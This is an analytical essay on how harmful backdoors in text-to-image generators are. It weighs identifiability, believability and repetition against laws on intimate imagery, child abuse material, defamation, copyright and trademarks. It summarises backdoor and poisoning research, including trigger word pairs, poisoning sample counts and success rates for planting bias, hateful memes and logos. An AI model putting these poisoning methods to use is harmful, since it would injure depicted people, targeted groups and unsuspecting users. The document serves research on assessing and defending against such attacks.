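An image can be identifiable, believable or identical every time without being all three. A cartoon of a president riding a dragon is identifiable but not believable. A realistic picture of an unknown man taking a bribe may be believable, but nobody can tell who he is. A stored picture of an abstract pattern would be identical every time without showing a person or an event.

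An instance backdoor mainly lets the attacker choose who appears, while the user's prompt still determines most of what that person is doing. If "beautiful car" produces a politician, a user who types "a beautiful car on a road" gets the politician on a road, which is surprising but hardly damaging. *FameBias* made the words "doctor" and "judge" produce Barack Obama and Narendra Modi, but an ordinary portrait of either man does not harm his reputation.

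To show a politician taking a bribe, the attacker has to control the event as well as the person's identity. Either a single stored picture or a full description that names the politician would do this. So although a fixed-image backdoor can't put the person into new scenes, it can damage their reputation more than an instance backdoor can.

The table shows which properties each kind of harm needs.

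| Harm | Identifiable subject | Believable event | Identical image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual image of someone who didn't consent | Needed | Not needed, though some laws require it | Not needed |
| Deceiving viewers about what someone did | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Lowering viewers' opinion of someone | Needed | Not always needed | Not needed |
| Copying a protected artwork or character | The owner must be able to match it to the original | Not needed | Not needed |
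| Suggesting a false link with a brand | Needed | The link must be believable | Not needed |
| Hidden advertising | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |

### Sexual images made without consent

The claim about instance control is easiest to defend for sexual images. A backdoor that adds nudity to pictures of invented people can distress the user, and some sexual images are illegal even when they show no real person. If the backdoor makes the generator produce nude images of a particular woman, it also harms her, even if she has never used the generator.

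*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries. In the survey, 2.2 per cent said they had been victims of deepfake pornography, which places a real person's likeness in fake sexual material, and 1.8 per cent admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share it. Both figures may be too low, because people can't report images they don't know about and perpetrators have a reason to keep quiet.

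People in countries with specific laws also reported these experiences, and Umbach and colleagues take this as a sign that the laws don't deter enough people. But a single survey can't show how common the images would have been without those laws.

Other surveys give very different figures. In a 2019 survey in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand, cited in New America's *A Weapon Against Women in Politics*, 14.1 per cent of respondents reported that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a digitally altered sexual image of them. The sample wasn't representative and the survey covered any digital alteration, so it doesn't show that AI-generated images were more common than Umbach and colleagues found.

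The surveys suggest that most victims are private citizens, as they must be if about one adult in fifty has had this experience, so a president is a misleading example. These victims may be recognisable only to friends, colleagues or classmates, but those are often the people whose opinion matters most to them. An assessor should therefore not assume that an unfamiliar face in a backdoor's output does not belong to a real person.

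Young people surveyed for Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) overwhelmingly described deepfake nudes as abuse that harms the person shown. The survey recorded the opinions of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 and did not measure the harm itself.

Public figures are also targets of sexualised deepfakes. The American Sunlight Project, a think tank that studies disinformation, found more than 35,000 mentions of such imagery on deepfake websites, depicting 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women (The 19th, 2024). Because this is a count of mentions, the number of separate images may be much smaller. *Female politicians hurt by sexualized deepfakes* (Wesolowski and Ali, 2026) reports that a sexualised fake of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, went viral and that she spoke publicly about the problem. None of these reports traces the images to a backdoor.

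*AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians' Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects* reports an experiment in which 1,904 people in the United States viewed a mock social media feed about an invented politician. Some saw explicit AI-generated images, while others saw private or neutral ones. The explicit images lowered ratings of the politician's trustworthiness, competence and leadership, and made participants less willing to vote for them. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the images harmed male politicians more than female ones. They had no detectable effect on participants' own political ambitions.

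This experiment is unusually relevant to image generators because it used still pictures. It also suggests that the subject need not be famous, since nobody had heard of the politician beforehand. Viewers only needed to connect the body in the picture with the candidate they were rating. But ratings can't measure the distress of a real person who discovers such an image, which can occur even if nobody votes differently.

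The harm also doesn't seem to depend on whether viewers believe the image is real. A person can feel humiliated when colleagues pass round a sexual picture of her, even if they all know it is fake. But the surveys don't separate realistic images from obvious fakes, so they can't show how much realism adds to the harm.

### Where the law on intimate images draws the line

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) refers to all three properties and gives each a different role. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an "identifiable individual" online without that person's consent, if further conditions are met. A person is identifiable if the image displays their face, likeness or another distinguishing characteristic, such as a unique birthmark, so the law can cover people who aren't famous and images that don't show a face.

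An image counts as a digital forgery only if a reasonable person couldn't distinguish it from an authentic picture of the individual. A sexual cartoon of a senator could therefore fall outside the offence even if the senator were recognisable.

When the victim is an adult, publishing the image is a crime under the Act only if the publisher intends to cause harm or causes it, including psychological, financial or reputational harm. The image must also not show something the person voluntarily exposed in public or a matter of public concern. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child.

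These conditions apply differently to each person involved in a backdoor attack. An attacker who types the trigger and posts the result would be knowingly publishing it. A user who gets the image unexpectedly and deletes it has not published it. It is less clear whether someone who uploads a backdoored model meets the conditions, because they distribute a means of producing the image, which others may generate later. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act doesn't define "knowingly" or "publish".

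The identifiability test also leaves some uncertainty. In *Everything You Need to Know About the Take It Down Act*, the law firm C.A. Goldberg asks whether the Act protects a woman whose body appears under someone else's face. A personalized backdoor could raise the same question if the attacker trained it on photographs of one person's body and another's face.

A victim may also find it hard to sue. According to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, published by the association of US state attorneys general (NAAG), the Act doesn't expressly give victims a right to sue. An earlier federal law lets them sue over authentic images, but whether it covers digital forgeries is unsettled.

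US law has a wider test for children. The definition of child pornography in Section 2256 of Title 18 of the US Code includes images altered or created so that an "identifiable minor" appears to engage in sexual conduct. The child must be recognisable as an actual person, but prosecutors don't have to prove who the child is. This part of the definition doesn't require the image to be indistinguishable from a photograph. Another part covers realistic images that depict no actual child.

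The European Union is also introducing a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery, which applies from 2 December 2026. Because the ban is part of the EU's rules on AI systems, it may affect companies that supply generators as well as people who publish the images.

### False pictures of what someone did

Several groups of researchers have tested viewers' responses to fakes that show a politician behaving badly, which are the closest to Huang and colleagues' example. None of the fakes came from a backdoored generator, and most were videos with sound, so the results apply only indirectly to still pictures from such a generator.

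In *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2020) showed 278 people in the Netherlands either a genuine clip of a leading Christian Democrat or a version in which he seemed to joke about Christ's crucifixion. The manipulated part lasted five seconds. On a seven-point scale, viewers of the fake rated him 4.31 on average, and viewers of the genuine clip rated him 4.62. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 0.06 to 0.56 points, so the effect could be very small or fairly substantial.

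Ratings of his party hardly differed, at 4.46 and 4.76 on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a drop of most of a point. This is weak evidence that the damage to him didn't spread to his party.

Dobber and colleagues also expected the fake to work better on people it was designed to offend. It had no significant effect on Christians as a whole. The researchers found one only when they narrowed the group to very religious people who had voted for the party before, which left 14 people who saw the fake and 10 who didn't. Their p-value of 0.04 for opinion of the politician matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives about 0.08, so this result is weak evidence.

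Few viewers noticed the manipulation. Of the 84 who rated the fake as lacking credibility or authenticity, only 12 said that the video had probably been altered. Many of the others expressed a general distrust of politicians, so a low credibility score doesn't necessarily mean that the viewer suspected a fake.

#### Damage without belief

Later experiments suggest that a fake can hurt a politician even when viewers doubt it. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) showed 802 Austrians a post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The post contained a genuine video, the same video with a misleading caption, a crudely edited version or a deepfake. Viewers didn't find the edited version or the deepfake very credible, but both left them with a false belief, and the deepfake also worsened their view of her.

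*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) describes an experiment that showed 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands fakes of varying plausibility. A plausible fake of a prominent Democrat was considerably more credible than an implausible one, but the implausible fakes damaged the politician's standing more. A fake that shows an outrageous act may be harder to believe and can still leave viewers with a worse impression of the person.

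The damage may not last. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a larger experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues, with more than 3,000 adults in the same two countries. The American fake made Nancy Pelosi seem to sympathise with the people who stormed the US Capitol, and the Dutch one showed the moderate politician Sybrand Buma giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech. Participants found the fakes much less believable than genuine videos, but still thought less of the politicians afterwards. Fact-checks further reduced belief in the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the damage faded within about a week.

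The fakes changed viewers' opinions of the politician more than their opinions about politics, since viewers didn't adopt the views they had heard. The effect was strongest among people who had initially supported the politician. Dobber and colleagues had found the reverse, with almost no effect among people who had previously voted for the politician's party. The experiments used different fakes, and Dobber and colleagues included only 60 such voters, so it isn't clear which pattern is more typical.

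#### Experiments that found little or no effect

Some fakes don't deceive viewers or change their votes. Chadwick's *Deepfakes and Disinformation* describes an experiment with 2,005 people in the UK that used a well-known fake of Barack Obama. A similar proportion of participants were deceived whether they saw a deceptive version or one that revealed the trick.

The same method can also work against one politician and fail against another. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, describes an Irish experiment with 443 people in which an undergraduate made the fakes. The best fake video of Simon Harris, now Ireland's deputy prime minister, reduced willingness to vote for him by 23 per cent, and an audio-only fake reduced it by 31 per cent. Fakes of the opposition leader, Mary Lou McDonald, had no effect on voting intentions. Both politicians were easy to recognise,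 so recognition alone can't explain the difference.

A fake picture may also be little more deceptive than the same lie in words. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes a study of 5,724 Americans by Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger. The study presented an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, a 2020 Democratic presidential candidate, as video, audio or text. The video deceived 42 per cent of participants, compared with 44 per cent for audio and 42 per cent for text.

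The evidence about their feelings towards Warren is less clear. According to figures from an earlier draft published by Nieman Lab, the video lowered her rating by 4.53 points on a 100-point scale, compared with seeing no fake. It lowered the rating by 2.94 points more than text did (p = 0.06). The draft calls that difference a null result, but the data are compatible with video having a much larger effect than text.

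In a second task, participants tried to tell genuine clips from fakes. Only 21 per cent spotted a fake of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about tax, while 89 per cent spotted one of Donald Trump announcing his resignation. An attacker who uses a president to cause as much controversy as possible may therefore produce a picture that few people believe.

#### What the experiments can say about instance control

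None of these experiments directly tests Huang and colleagues' claim. They compare a fake of a politician with a genuine video, with other kinds of fake or with no fake, so the politician is recognisable throughout. To test the claim, researchers would need to show the same scene with a known politician and with a stranger, and measure the harm in each case. They would also need to decide whose harm to count. An invented stranger has no reputation to lose, so part of the claim is true by definition.

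The results are harder to apply to image generators because in most of the experiments the damage came from what the politician seemed to say, and an image generator can't reproduce a voice. The Irish fake of Harris worked without any moving picture. A still image can show a politician taking an envelope of cash, but it can't show him joking about the crucifixion unless someone adds a caption.

Unlike someone scrolling through a news feed, a user who triggers a backdoor knows that a generator has just made the picture, and so is unlikely to believe that it records a real event. Other people may believe it if the user or the attacker publishes it without saying that it was generated. The experiments on doubtful fakes suggest that even the user might think less of the politician, but the viewers in those experiments did not have such certain proof that the video was fake.

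In real campaigns, the word "deepfake" is a poor guide to whether a video deceives. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes a Republican committee's video in which a recognisable James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate, appears to read aloud his old social media posts. He did write the posts, but he never gave this reading, and a tiny label marks the video as AI-generated. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* reports that most of the political deepfakes in one incident database weren't intended to mislead. Many were satire, and others promoted the politician they showed.

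AI's effect on elections also appears smaller than many people predicted. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that other factors, including politicians' willingness to lie, largely overshadowed AI in the national elections of 2023 and 2024. Generators have improved since then, so this is weaker evidence about future elections.

#### Defamation

In defamation law, a false statement harms someone only if that person can be identified. In the United States, the claimant must show that the statement was "of and concerning" them, and other common-law countries have a similar rule. A picture can meet this condition without a caption if viewers would reasonably think it showed the claimant. A fake picture of a politician taking a bribe might therefore defame a recognisable senator, but it wouldn't normally defame any politician if viewers couldn't tell who it showed.

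Viewers must also be able to take the picture as a statement of fact, which usually rules out an obvious cartoon. An American public official also has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. An attacker who planted the picture would know it was false, but a user who posted it by mistake might not.

A class backdoor could still harm someone by accident. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), an English newspaper had to pay damages to a barrister because readers thought a fictional character with his name was based on him. A generator that draws "a corrupt official" might similarly produce a real official's face. That official would be identifiable even though the attacker hadn't chosen whose face appeared.

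### What repeating the same image changes

All of these harms can occur even if the backdoor produces a different image each time, but repeating the same image can affect how convincing a fake becomes and how easily the victim can have it removed.

Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Does repetition increase the credibility of AI-generated images?*, showed participants genuine and AI-generated pictures, then asked them to judge a mixture of repeated and new ones. Participants found the repeated pictures more credible, whether genuine or AI-generated. This effect could make the output of a fixed-image backdoor more credible if many users published it and the same viewers saw it several times.

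Familiarity may matter less when the event is outlandish. In the experiment Petrova describes, seeing the fake of Pelosi twice didn't make it more believable, but it damaged her reputation further among American participants.

An instance backdoor gives an attacker a different advantage because its pictures are harder to remove. The U.S. Congress gave online platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removing intimate images published without consent. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to find "known identical copies". One request could therefore remove many copies of a fixed-image backdoor's picture. If an instance backdoor produces a hundred different pictures of the same woman, she may have to find and report each one.

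This argument supports Huang and colleagues' position better than the comparison between a president and a "person" does. The fixed image and the new scenes show the same individual, so the extra burden on her comes from the variety of scenes that instance control makes possible. That burden arises only if someone publishes the pictures.

### Artworks and characters

Whether a backdoor copies a style or a particular work often decides whether the artwork's owner has a legal claim. Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. This rule is in the TRIPS agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, which most countries have joined. A backdoor that turns pictures into watercolours or pixel art therefore copies nothing that any one artist owns. Even imitating a living artist's style usually doesn't infringe copyright, unless the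 picture also reproduces protected parts of that artist's works.

A backdoor that reproduces one protected painting raises a copyright question. Copying a substantial part of the original expression can be enough to infringe, even if the copy is inexact. The image doesn't have to be believable, since a painting of a dragon has the same protection as a realistic portrait.

The owner of an obscure photograph can show that a generator's output matches it, even if almost nobody else would recognise the photograph. An assessor who relies on public recognition could miss this kind of harm. A reverse image search, which looks for matching pictures online, would be more useful than asking viewers whether they recognise the work.

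Instance control matters more when the target is a character, because US courts protect sufficiently distinctive characters as well as the individual drawings they appear in. A backdoor could therefore infringe copyright by putting a character into a scene nobody had drawn before. The version of the character also matters, so the label "Mickey Mouse" in an attack's list of targets isn't enough to determine whether an image infringes. The earliest Mickey Mouse films, from 1928, entered the public domain in the United States in 2024, but later versions of the character can still be protected.

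The way the backdoor was made may also help the artwork's owner show copying. Someone who produces a similar picture by chance, without having seen the original, hasn't copied it, but an attacker who trained a model on pictures of the work can't easily claim coincidence. Responsibility for each later copy may be harder to decide, because the attacker chose the work, a company may run the model and a user typed the prompt.

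In SilentBadDiffusion, the copyright owner, usually the victim, plants the backdoor to harm the company whose model is attacked. If the company could prove this, it would have a strong argument against a copyright claim. The attack counts as a success when a generated image scores high enough for similarity to the original, but that score isn't a legal test. An image that barely passes may share little more than a general look with the original.

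### Brands

A backdoor that targets a brand can harm the brand's owner, its competitors or the person using the generator, depending on what else the image shows.

Suppose a news site uses a generator to illustrate an article about battery fires. The writer asks for "an electric car on fire", and a backdoor like the one Jiang and colleagues built adds a Tesla logo. Readers may conclude that the article is about Tesla. A class backdoor that drew an ordinary car would harm no particular company, so the harm here comes from the attacker's control over the brand. Readers have to be able to recognise the logo and believe that Tesla is connected to the fire, but the car can look different every time.

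The harm is different if the brand's owner benefits. In tests by Vice and colleagues, a user who asked for a burger often got one with McDonald's branding, which is close to what the user wanted. Someone who publishes the picture then advertises McDonald's without payment and perhaps without noticing. Rival restaurants lose some attention, and readers see what is in effect an unlabelled advertisement. These harms don't depend on anyone believing that the picture shows a real event. McDonald's could suffer too if people suspected it of planting the backdoor.

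Trademark law treats some of these cases as harm to the owner. US law forbids commercial uses of a mark that are likely to confuse people about whether a company made, sponsored or approved something. Owners of famous marks can also object to some commercial uses that damage the mark's reputation without confusing anyone. A logo in a private user's picture will often fall outside both rules because the user isn't selling anything.

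A logo can harm a brand only if the audience knows the brand. A stranger who saw one of the logos that Jang and colleagues invented would not associate it with any company. The attacker can control such a logo very precisely without harming any brand, although the user still gets a picture with an unwanted mark on it.

It is uncertain how much harm brand backdoors do. Vice and colleagues, like Jang and colleagues, counted brands and logos but didn't test whether the pictures changed anyone's opinion of a company or what anyone bought. Researchers could estimate that effect by showing people the same scenes with and without the logo, then comparing what they think of the company and which products they choose.

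## Harm that does not depend on a recognisable subject

Suppose a school uses a backdoored generator to illustrate worksheets. If a pupil asks for a cat, an ordinary portrait of a president would be odd but harmless, while an explicit picture of an invented adult could be upsetting. The less specific backdoor does more harm here because the harm comes from the explicit content rather than the person shown.

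Some harms grow as the output becomes less specific. A backdoor meant to change how people imagine doctors has to produce many different doctors, because users would notice if the same face appeared every time. An attacker who wants to corrupt a synthetic training set also needs variety, because dataset builders often remove duplicates.

Consistent with this objection, Jiang and colleagues expect biased, harmful and advertising content to influence users' views more than a preset image or a style would, and so to have more serious consequences. This ranking is a judgement, like the claim about the president, because they measured whether the target appeared, not what users thought of it.

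### Explicit and violent images that nobody requested

The backdoors that Briglia and colleagues built add nudity or violence without controlling who is in the picture. A user who wanted a street scene would be as shocked by violence against an invented person as by violence against a real stranger. The victim's identity would add to the harm only if the user recognised them. Briglia and colleagues tested the images, not users' reactions, so their success rates measure how often a triggered prompt produces this content, but not how much distress it causes.

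### Images that attack a group

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, made image generators produce hateful memes in response to prompts such as "a photo of a cat". One of their four targets was the Happy Merchant, an antisemitic caricature. They imagine an attacker who chooses a prompt that members of the targeted group are likely to type, so that the people the picture insults see it first.

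This attack has to produce a specific caricature, because viewers must recognise it to understand the insult. A picture of just any cartoon man would fail. However, the caricature depicts no real person, and the victims are a whole group. The copy doesn't have to be exact, because Wu and colleagues only required the main features to be recognisable.

Researchers trained Stable Diffusion 2 on a few variants of each of four memes. Twenty pictures were enough to produce a close resemblance for all four, and five were enough for the Happy Merchant. The basic attack was poorly hidden. Prompts for dogs, trucks and aeroplanes also produced images resembling the Happy Merchant caricature, and the FID of images from ordinary prompts rose from 40.4 to 91.9. A modified version of the attack brought the FID back down to 49.4. The spread to other prompts makes the attack more likely to be discovered,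 but it exposes more people to the images until that happens.

Other propaganda doesn't need a particular symbol. A campaign against immigration could use a picture of unknown men climbing a fence, as long as viewers take them for migrants. The lack of a named victim doesn't make a false picture less misleading, but it may make it hard for anyone to sue, because in common-law countries a statement about a large group doesn't normally defame its individual members.

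### Backdoors that change who appears

*Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed tests of planted social bias. The backdoor keeps everything the user asked for and changes something the prompt left open. A request for a doctor reading a chart still produces that scene, but the doctor is much more likely to have dark skin. Each trigger is a pair of ordinary words, and the full effect is supposed to appear only when both are present.

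For each backdoor, they generated 6,000 images from 300 varied prompts and had the LLaVA model check each one for the planted feature. The last column shows the results for prompts containing only the first word of the pair.

| Trigger words | Planted feature | Both words: clean model | Both words: backdoored model | First word only: clean, then backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor", "reading" | Dark skin | 18.2% | 80.8% | 16.6%, 33.9% |
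| "professor", "cinematic" | Female | 8.6% | 68.5% | 14.7%, 59.7% |
| "Chinese", "eating" | Old | 43.9% | 68.8% | 32.1%, 42.6% |
| "president", "writing" | Bald, with a red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% | 8.5%, 18.6% |
| "president", "writing" | Yellow wall | 13.5% | 50.2% | 19.4%, 20.4% |
| "Einstein", "writing" | Top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% | 7.8%, 13.4% |

Naseh and colleagues summarise the increases as fourfold to eightfold, but the rate for old people rose only about 1.6-fold, because the clean model already drew them often. The result for doctors may also be slightly inaccurate, because the researchers asked LLaVA whether an image showed a dark-skinned person, and a patient in the background could count. In a check of 500 images, people agreed with LLaVA 97.6 per cent of the time. This shows that LLaVA recognised skin colour well, but it may not show whether the dark-skinned person was the doctor.

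#### How many prompts the triggers reach

Users could type these words by accident, but the pairs seem to be rare. Naseh and colleagues searched two large collections of real prompts and found too few that contained both words of a pair, so they had GPT-4 write the test prompts. In a collection of 400 million captioned web pictures, only 791 captions contained both "doctor" and "reading", and seven contained both "professor" and "cinematic". Captions aren't prompts, but these counts suggest that few users would activate the backdoor as designed.

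The backdoor's unintended effect on single words may matter more for harm than its intended effect, because it may reach more people. "Professor" is a far more common request than "cinematic professor", and by itself it raised the share of women from 14.7 to 59.7 per cent. Naseh and colleagues treat this effect as a flaw in the attack because it makes the backdoor less selective.

#### A shift is not always a harm

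Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDebias*, define bias as a difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{Bias}(c,a)=P(a\mid c)-P_{\text{desired}}(a\mid c)$$

Here $c$ is a concept in the prompt, such as a professor, and $a$ is an attribute the prompt didn't specify, such as being female. The first probability comes from the generator, but somebody has to choose the second. If the desired share of women is half, the clean model's bias for "professor" is 14.7 − 50 = −35.3 points, and the backdoored model's is +9.7. By that standard, the attack made the pictures of professors more balanced.

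*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, separates representation bias, in which some groups appear more often than others, from stereotyping bias, in which the model links a group to a role or trait without being prompted to. A backdoor that makes more doctors dark-skinned changes representation, but it hardly repeats a common demeaning stereotype. Naseh and colleagues call their examples benign and note that the same method could correct a skewed generator. Their results are good evidence that an attacker can shift the proportions a long way, but they don't establish how much harm this would do, because that would depend on the direction of the shift.

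#### Whether users would notice

Naseh and colleagues didn't ask any users, but they infer that users would overlook the change because the pictures still match the prompts. With both triggers, the CLIP score for the doctor prompts was 20.1, compared with 20.2 for the clean model.

The inference is reasonable for a single picture, but less so for ten. If the pictures are independent, a clean model would draw eight or more dark-skinned doctors in fewer than one in 20,000 sets of ten, while the backdoored model would average about eight per set. A tester who used the trigger words and knew the normal rate would soon see the difference, but most users know neither the trigger nor the rate.

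Automated checks may also miss moderate shifts. Cai and colleagues report 91.6 per cent accuracy in detecting planted biases across 17 backdoors, but people had first selected images that clearly showed the planted feature. Their method flags a feature only if it appears more than 60 percentage points above the expected rate. If the expected rates are those of the clean model, only the doctor backdoor in the table would exceed that threshold.

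*Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a related attack, in which a small module added to the generator gives its pictures a gloomier or more cheerful mood. The module acts on every prompt, so it isn't strictly a backdoor, although the paper suggests a provider could apply it only to users in certain places. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, LLaVA, a vision-language model, rated 80.2 per cent of the altered pictures more negative than the originals, against 14.4 per cent when it compared pairs of unaltered pictures. On SDXL, the increase was about half as large.

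They then showed pairs of original and altered pictures to 24 people. When asked which picture was more likely to contain an implanted bias, participants chose the altered one 35.8 per cent of the time and the original 35.7 per cent, and were otherwise unsure. When asked which picture was more negative, they chose the altered one 67.3 per cent of the time and the original 8.9 per cent. They noticed the negativity but didn't take it as a sign of tampering. The sample was small, but ordinary users would be even less likely to suspect anything, since they have no original to compare with.

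### What skewed pictures do to viewers

Naseh and colleagues leave the effect on users' beliefs to future research. Experiments with pictures from search engines and unmodified generators suggest that such an effect exists.

In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault and colleagues had more than 400 Americans search Google for either pictures or written descriptions of occupations. Afterwards, those who had searched for pictures associated occupations more strongly with one gender than the others did, and the difference was still there three days later.

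In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot prompted Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and about 85 per cent of the results showed white men. They asked 100 participants to pick the person most likely to be a financial manager from groups of people of different races and genders. Participants chose white men about 32 per cent of the time before seeing the generated pictures and about 38 per cent afterwards. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

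A shift of six points after a brief exposure is modest for one person, but it could matter if it affected many people who make hiring decisions. Neither experiment measured such decisions. Participants saw many skewed pictures in a short time, whereas a backdoor with a rare trigger might show each user only one or two. The results therefore apply best to a backdoor triggered by common words, or to a provider that alters every picture.

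### Corrupted training data

Developers sometimes train new models on generated pictures, and Chen, Song and Li worried that a backdoor could fill such training sets with unsuitable material. Demographic skew could enter in the same way. Suppose a company generates pictures of doctors to train another system, and 5 per cent of its prompts contain both "doctor" and "reading". On Naseh and colleagues' figures, those prompts would raise the overall share of dark-skinned doctors by about 3 percentage points. The other 95 per cent, which contain "doctor" but not "reading", would add more than 16 points, so most of the skew would again be unintended.

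The next model is less certain to learn the skew. Jang and colleagues found that a logo could pass from one generator to another, but a logo is a repeated shape rather than a change in proportions. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) examines the question for language models, with a student model learning from harmless-looking text written by a teacher model with a planted stereotype. Both models came from the same family and neither produced images, so that research applies only indirectly to image generators.

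Skew that an attacker introduces through a generator's own training data is better documented. Naseh and colleagues mixed 400 poisoned pictures into collections of up to 200,000, and the trained generator showed the planted feature much more often than an unpoisoned generator did. Further training on as many as 50,000 clean pictures reduced the effect but did not remove it.

### Sexual images of children that show no real child

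Unlike the law on intimate images of adults, the law on sexual images of children can impose liability even if nobody can identify a victim.

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that appeared to show minors in sexual conduct but involved no real child. The Court had allowed earlier bans because making the images harmed children, and it held that this reason didn't apply to images made without real children. It did not consider the part of the law that covered altered pictures of identifiable children.

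In 2003, Congress passed an obscenity statute, Section 1466A of Title 18 of the US Code, that covers drawings and computer-generated images of minors, even if the minor depicted doesn't exist. Prosecutors generally have to prove that the image is obscene, including that it is patently offensive by community standards and has no serious artistic or other value. A separate provision covers certain extreme images that lack such value. An image can therefore be illegal in the United States even if it doesn't show an identifiable child, though prosecution is easier when it does.

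The law on private possession is less settled. In *United States v. Anderegg* (2025), a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children who didn't exist, because a Supreme Court decision protects the possession of obscene material at home. The judge allowed charges of producing and distributing such images to proceed, and the government appealed the dismissal.

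The law in England and Wales is stricter. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", which are images that look like photographs, and applies if the main impression is that the person shown is a child. It requires neither a real child nor proof of obscenity. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 prohibits possessing some images that don't look like photographs, including drawings.

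A 2011 European Union directive requires member states to criminalise "realistic images" of children in sexual conduct, but lets them exempt a person who makes such images solely for private use, if no real child was involved and there is no risk of distribution. The EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery that applies from December 2026 also covers child sexual abuse material.

Section 1466A applies to people who act knowingly, so it may not cover a user who unexpectedly gets such an image from a backdoor. Someone charged with possession also has a defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. The attacker, by contrast, may be liable for the model itself. A 2025 UK government bill included an offence of making or supplying a program adapted to create child sexual abuse images, which could cover a generator with a backdoor for that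 purpose.

### When the same content is available elsewhere

Defenders of Huang and colleagues' ranking could reply that generic content is easy to find without a backdoor and harms no named person. An attacker who wants a violent picture of no one in particular can search the web or use an open model, but may find it much harder to get a convincing picture of a specific private citizen.

The argument that similar images are already available is convincing when the person who types the trigger wants the picture. A backdoor that gives such a user legal pornography with invented adults adds very little to what they could already find. Much the same is true of propaganda about a type of person, since a campaigner can use an old photograph or an ordinary prompt. The argument fails as a legal defence for sexual images of children, because the existence of other illegal images doesn't make a new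 one lawful.

The reply that such pictures are already available elsewhere also fails when the user doesn't want the picture. If a child asks for a cat and gets pornography, or a Jewish user gets an antisemitic caricature without asking for one, similar pictures on other websites don't reduce their distress. They are victims even though the picture doesn't show them.

For social bias, the reply is partly right. *FairFlow* (2026) describes how ordinary prompts produce demographic stereotypes even in generators that nobody has attacked. Huang, Jin and colleagues cite an analysis in which more than 80 per cent of Stable Diffusion's pictures of detainees showed dark-skinned people, although people of colour make up less than half of the US prison population. An assessor should therefore count only the change the backdoor causes. That change may be negligible if the clean model already has the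 same skew, but large if the backdoor reverses a correction the developer has made. The lack of a named victim matters less here, because small effects on each member of a group can add up to serious harm.

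## Estimating harm from reach, detection and available alternatives

A backdoor that users discover after ten prompts does little harm in total, however damaging each image might be. To compare two backdoors, an assessor has to combine the harm of a single image with the number of images each backdoor produces:

$$H=N\,q\,a\,\big[m\,h_r+(1-m)\,h_g\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts people run before someone discovers the backdoor, $q$ is the share of those prompts that contain the trigger, and $a$ is the attack success rate. A share $m$ of the successful images shows a recognisable person, brand or artwork. Each of these does harm $h_r$ on average, and each of the others does harm $h_g$. Harm has no natural unit, so both values are judgements, but a comparison requires only their ratio.

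The share $m$ covers only successful attacks, whereas the instance match rate also counts failed attacks as misses. Multiplying the instance match rate by the success rate would therefore count the failures twice. In the earlier example, every triggered image showed a dog, so the estimate of 65 per cent can be used for either measure.

### A comparison with invented figures

Suppose one backdoor produces explicit pictures of people in general and another, an instance backdoor, produces explicit pictures of one real person. Users discover the instance backdoor sooner because the same face keeps appearing. All the figures in the table are invented, including the 65 per cent, which comes from the dog example.

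| | Class backdoor | Instance backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts before discovery | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Prompts with the trigger (1%) | 1,000 | 200 |
| Successful images (90%) | 900 | 180 |
| Images that show the real person (65% of 180) | 0 | 117 |
| Images that show somebody unrecognisable | 900 | 63 |

The instance backdoor does more harm only if

$$117h_r+63h_g>900h_g,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{h_r}{h_g}>\frac{837}{117}\approx 7.2.$$

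For the instance backdoor to do more harm, a recognisable image would have to be more than about 7.2 times as harmful as a generic one. If both backdoors ran for 100,000 prompts, the instance backdoor would produce 585 recognisable images and 315 others. It would then do more harm even if a recognisable image were only slightly more harmful than a generic one. Huang and colleagues don't consider reach in their argument about the president, so the argument works best when both backdoors reach the same number of people.

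For other figures, let $R$ be the number of successful images from the class backdoor for each one from the instance backdoor. The break-even ratio is

$$\frac{h_r}{h_g}=1+\frac{R-1}{m}.$$

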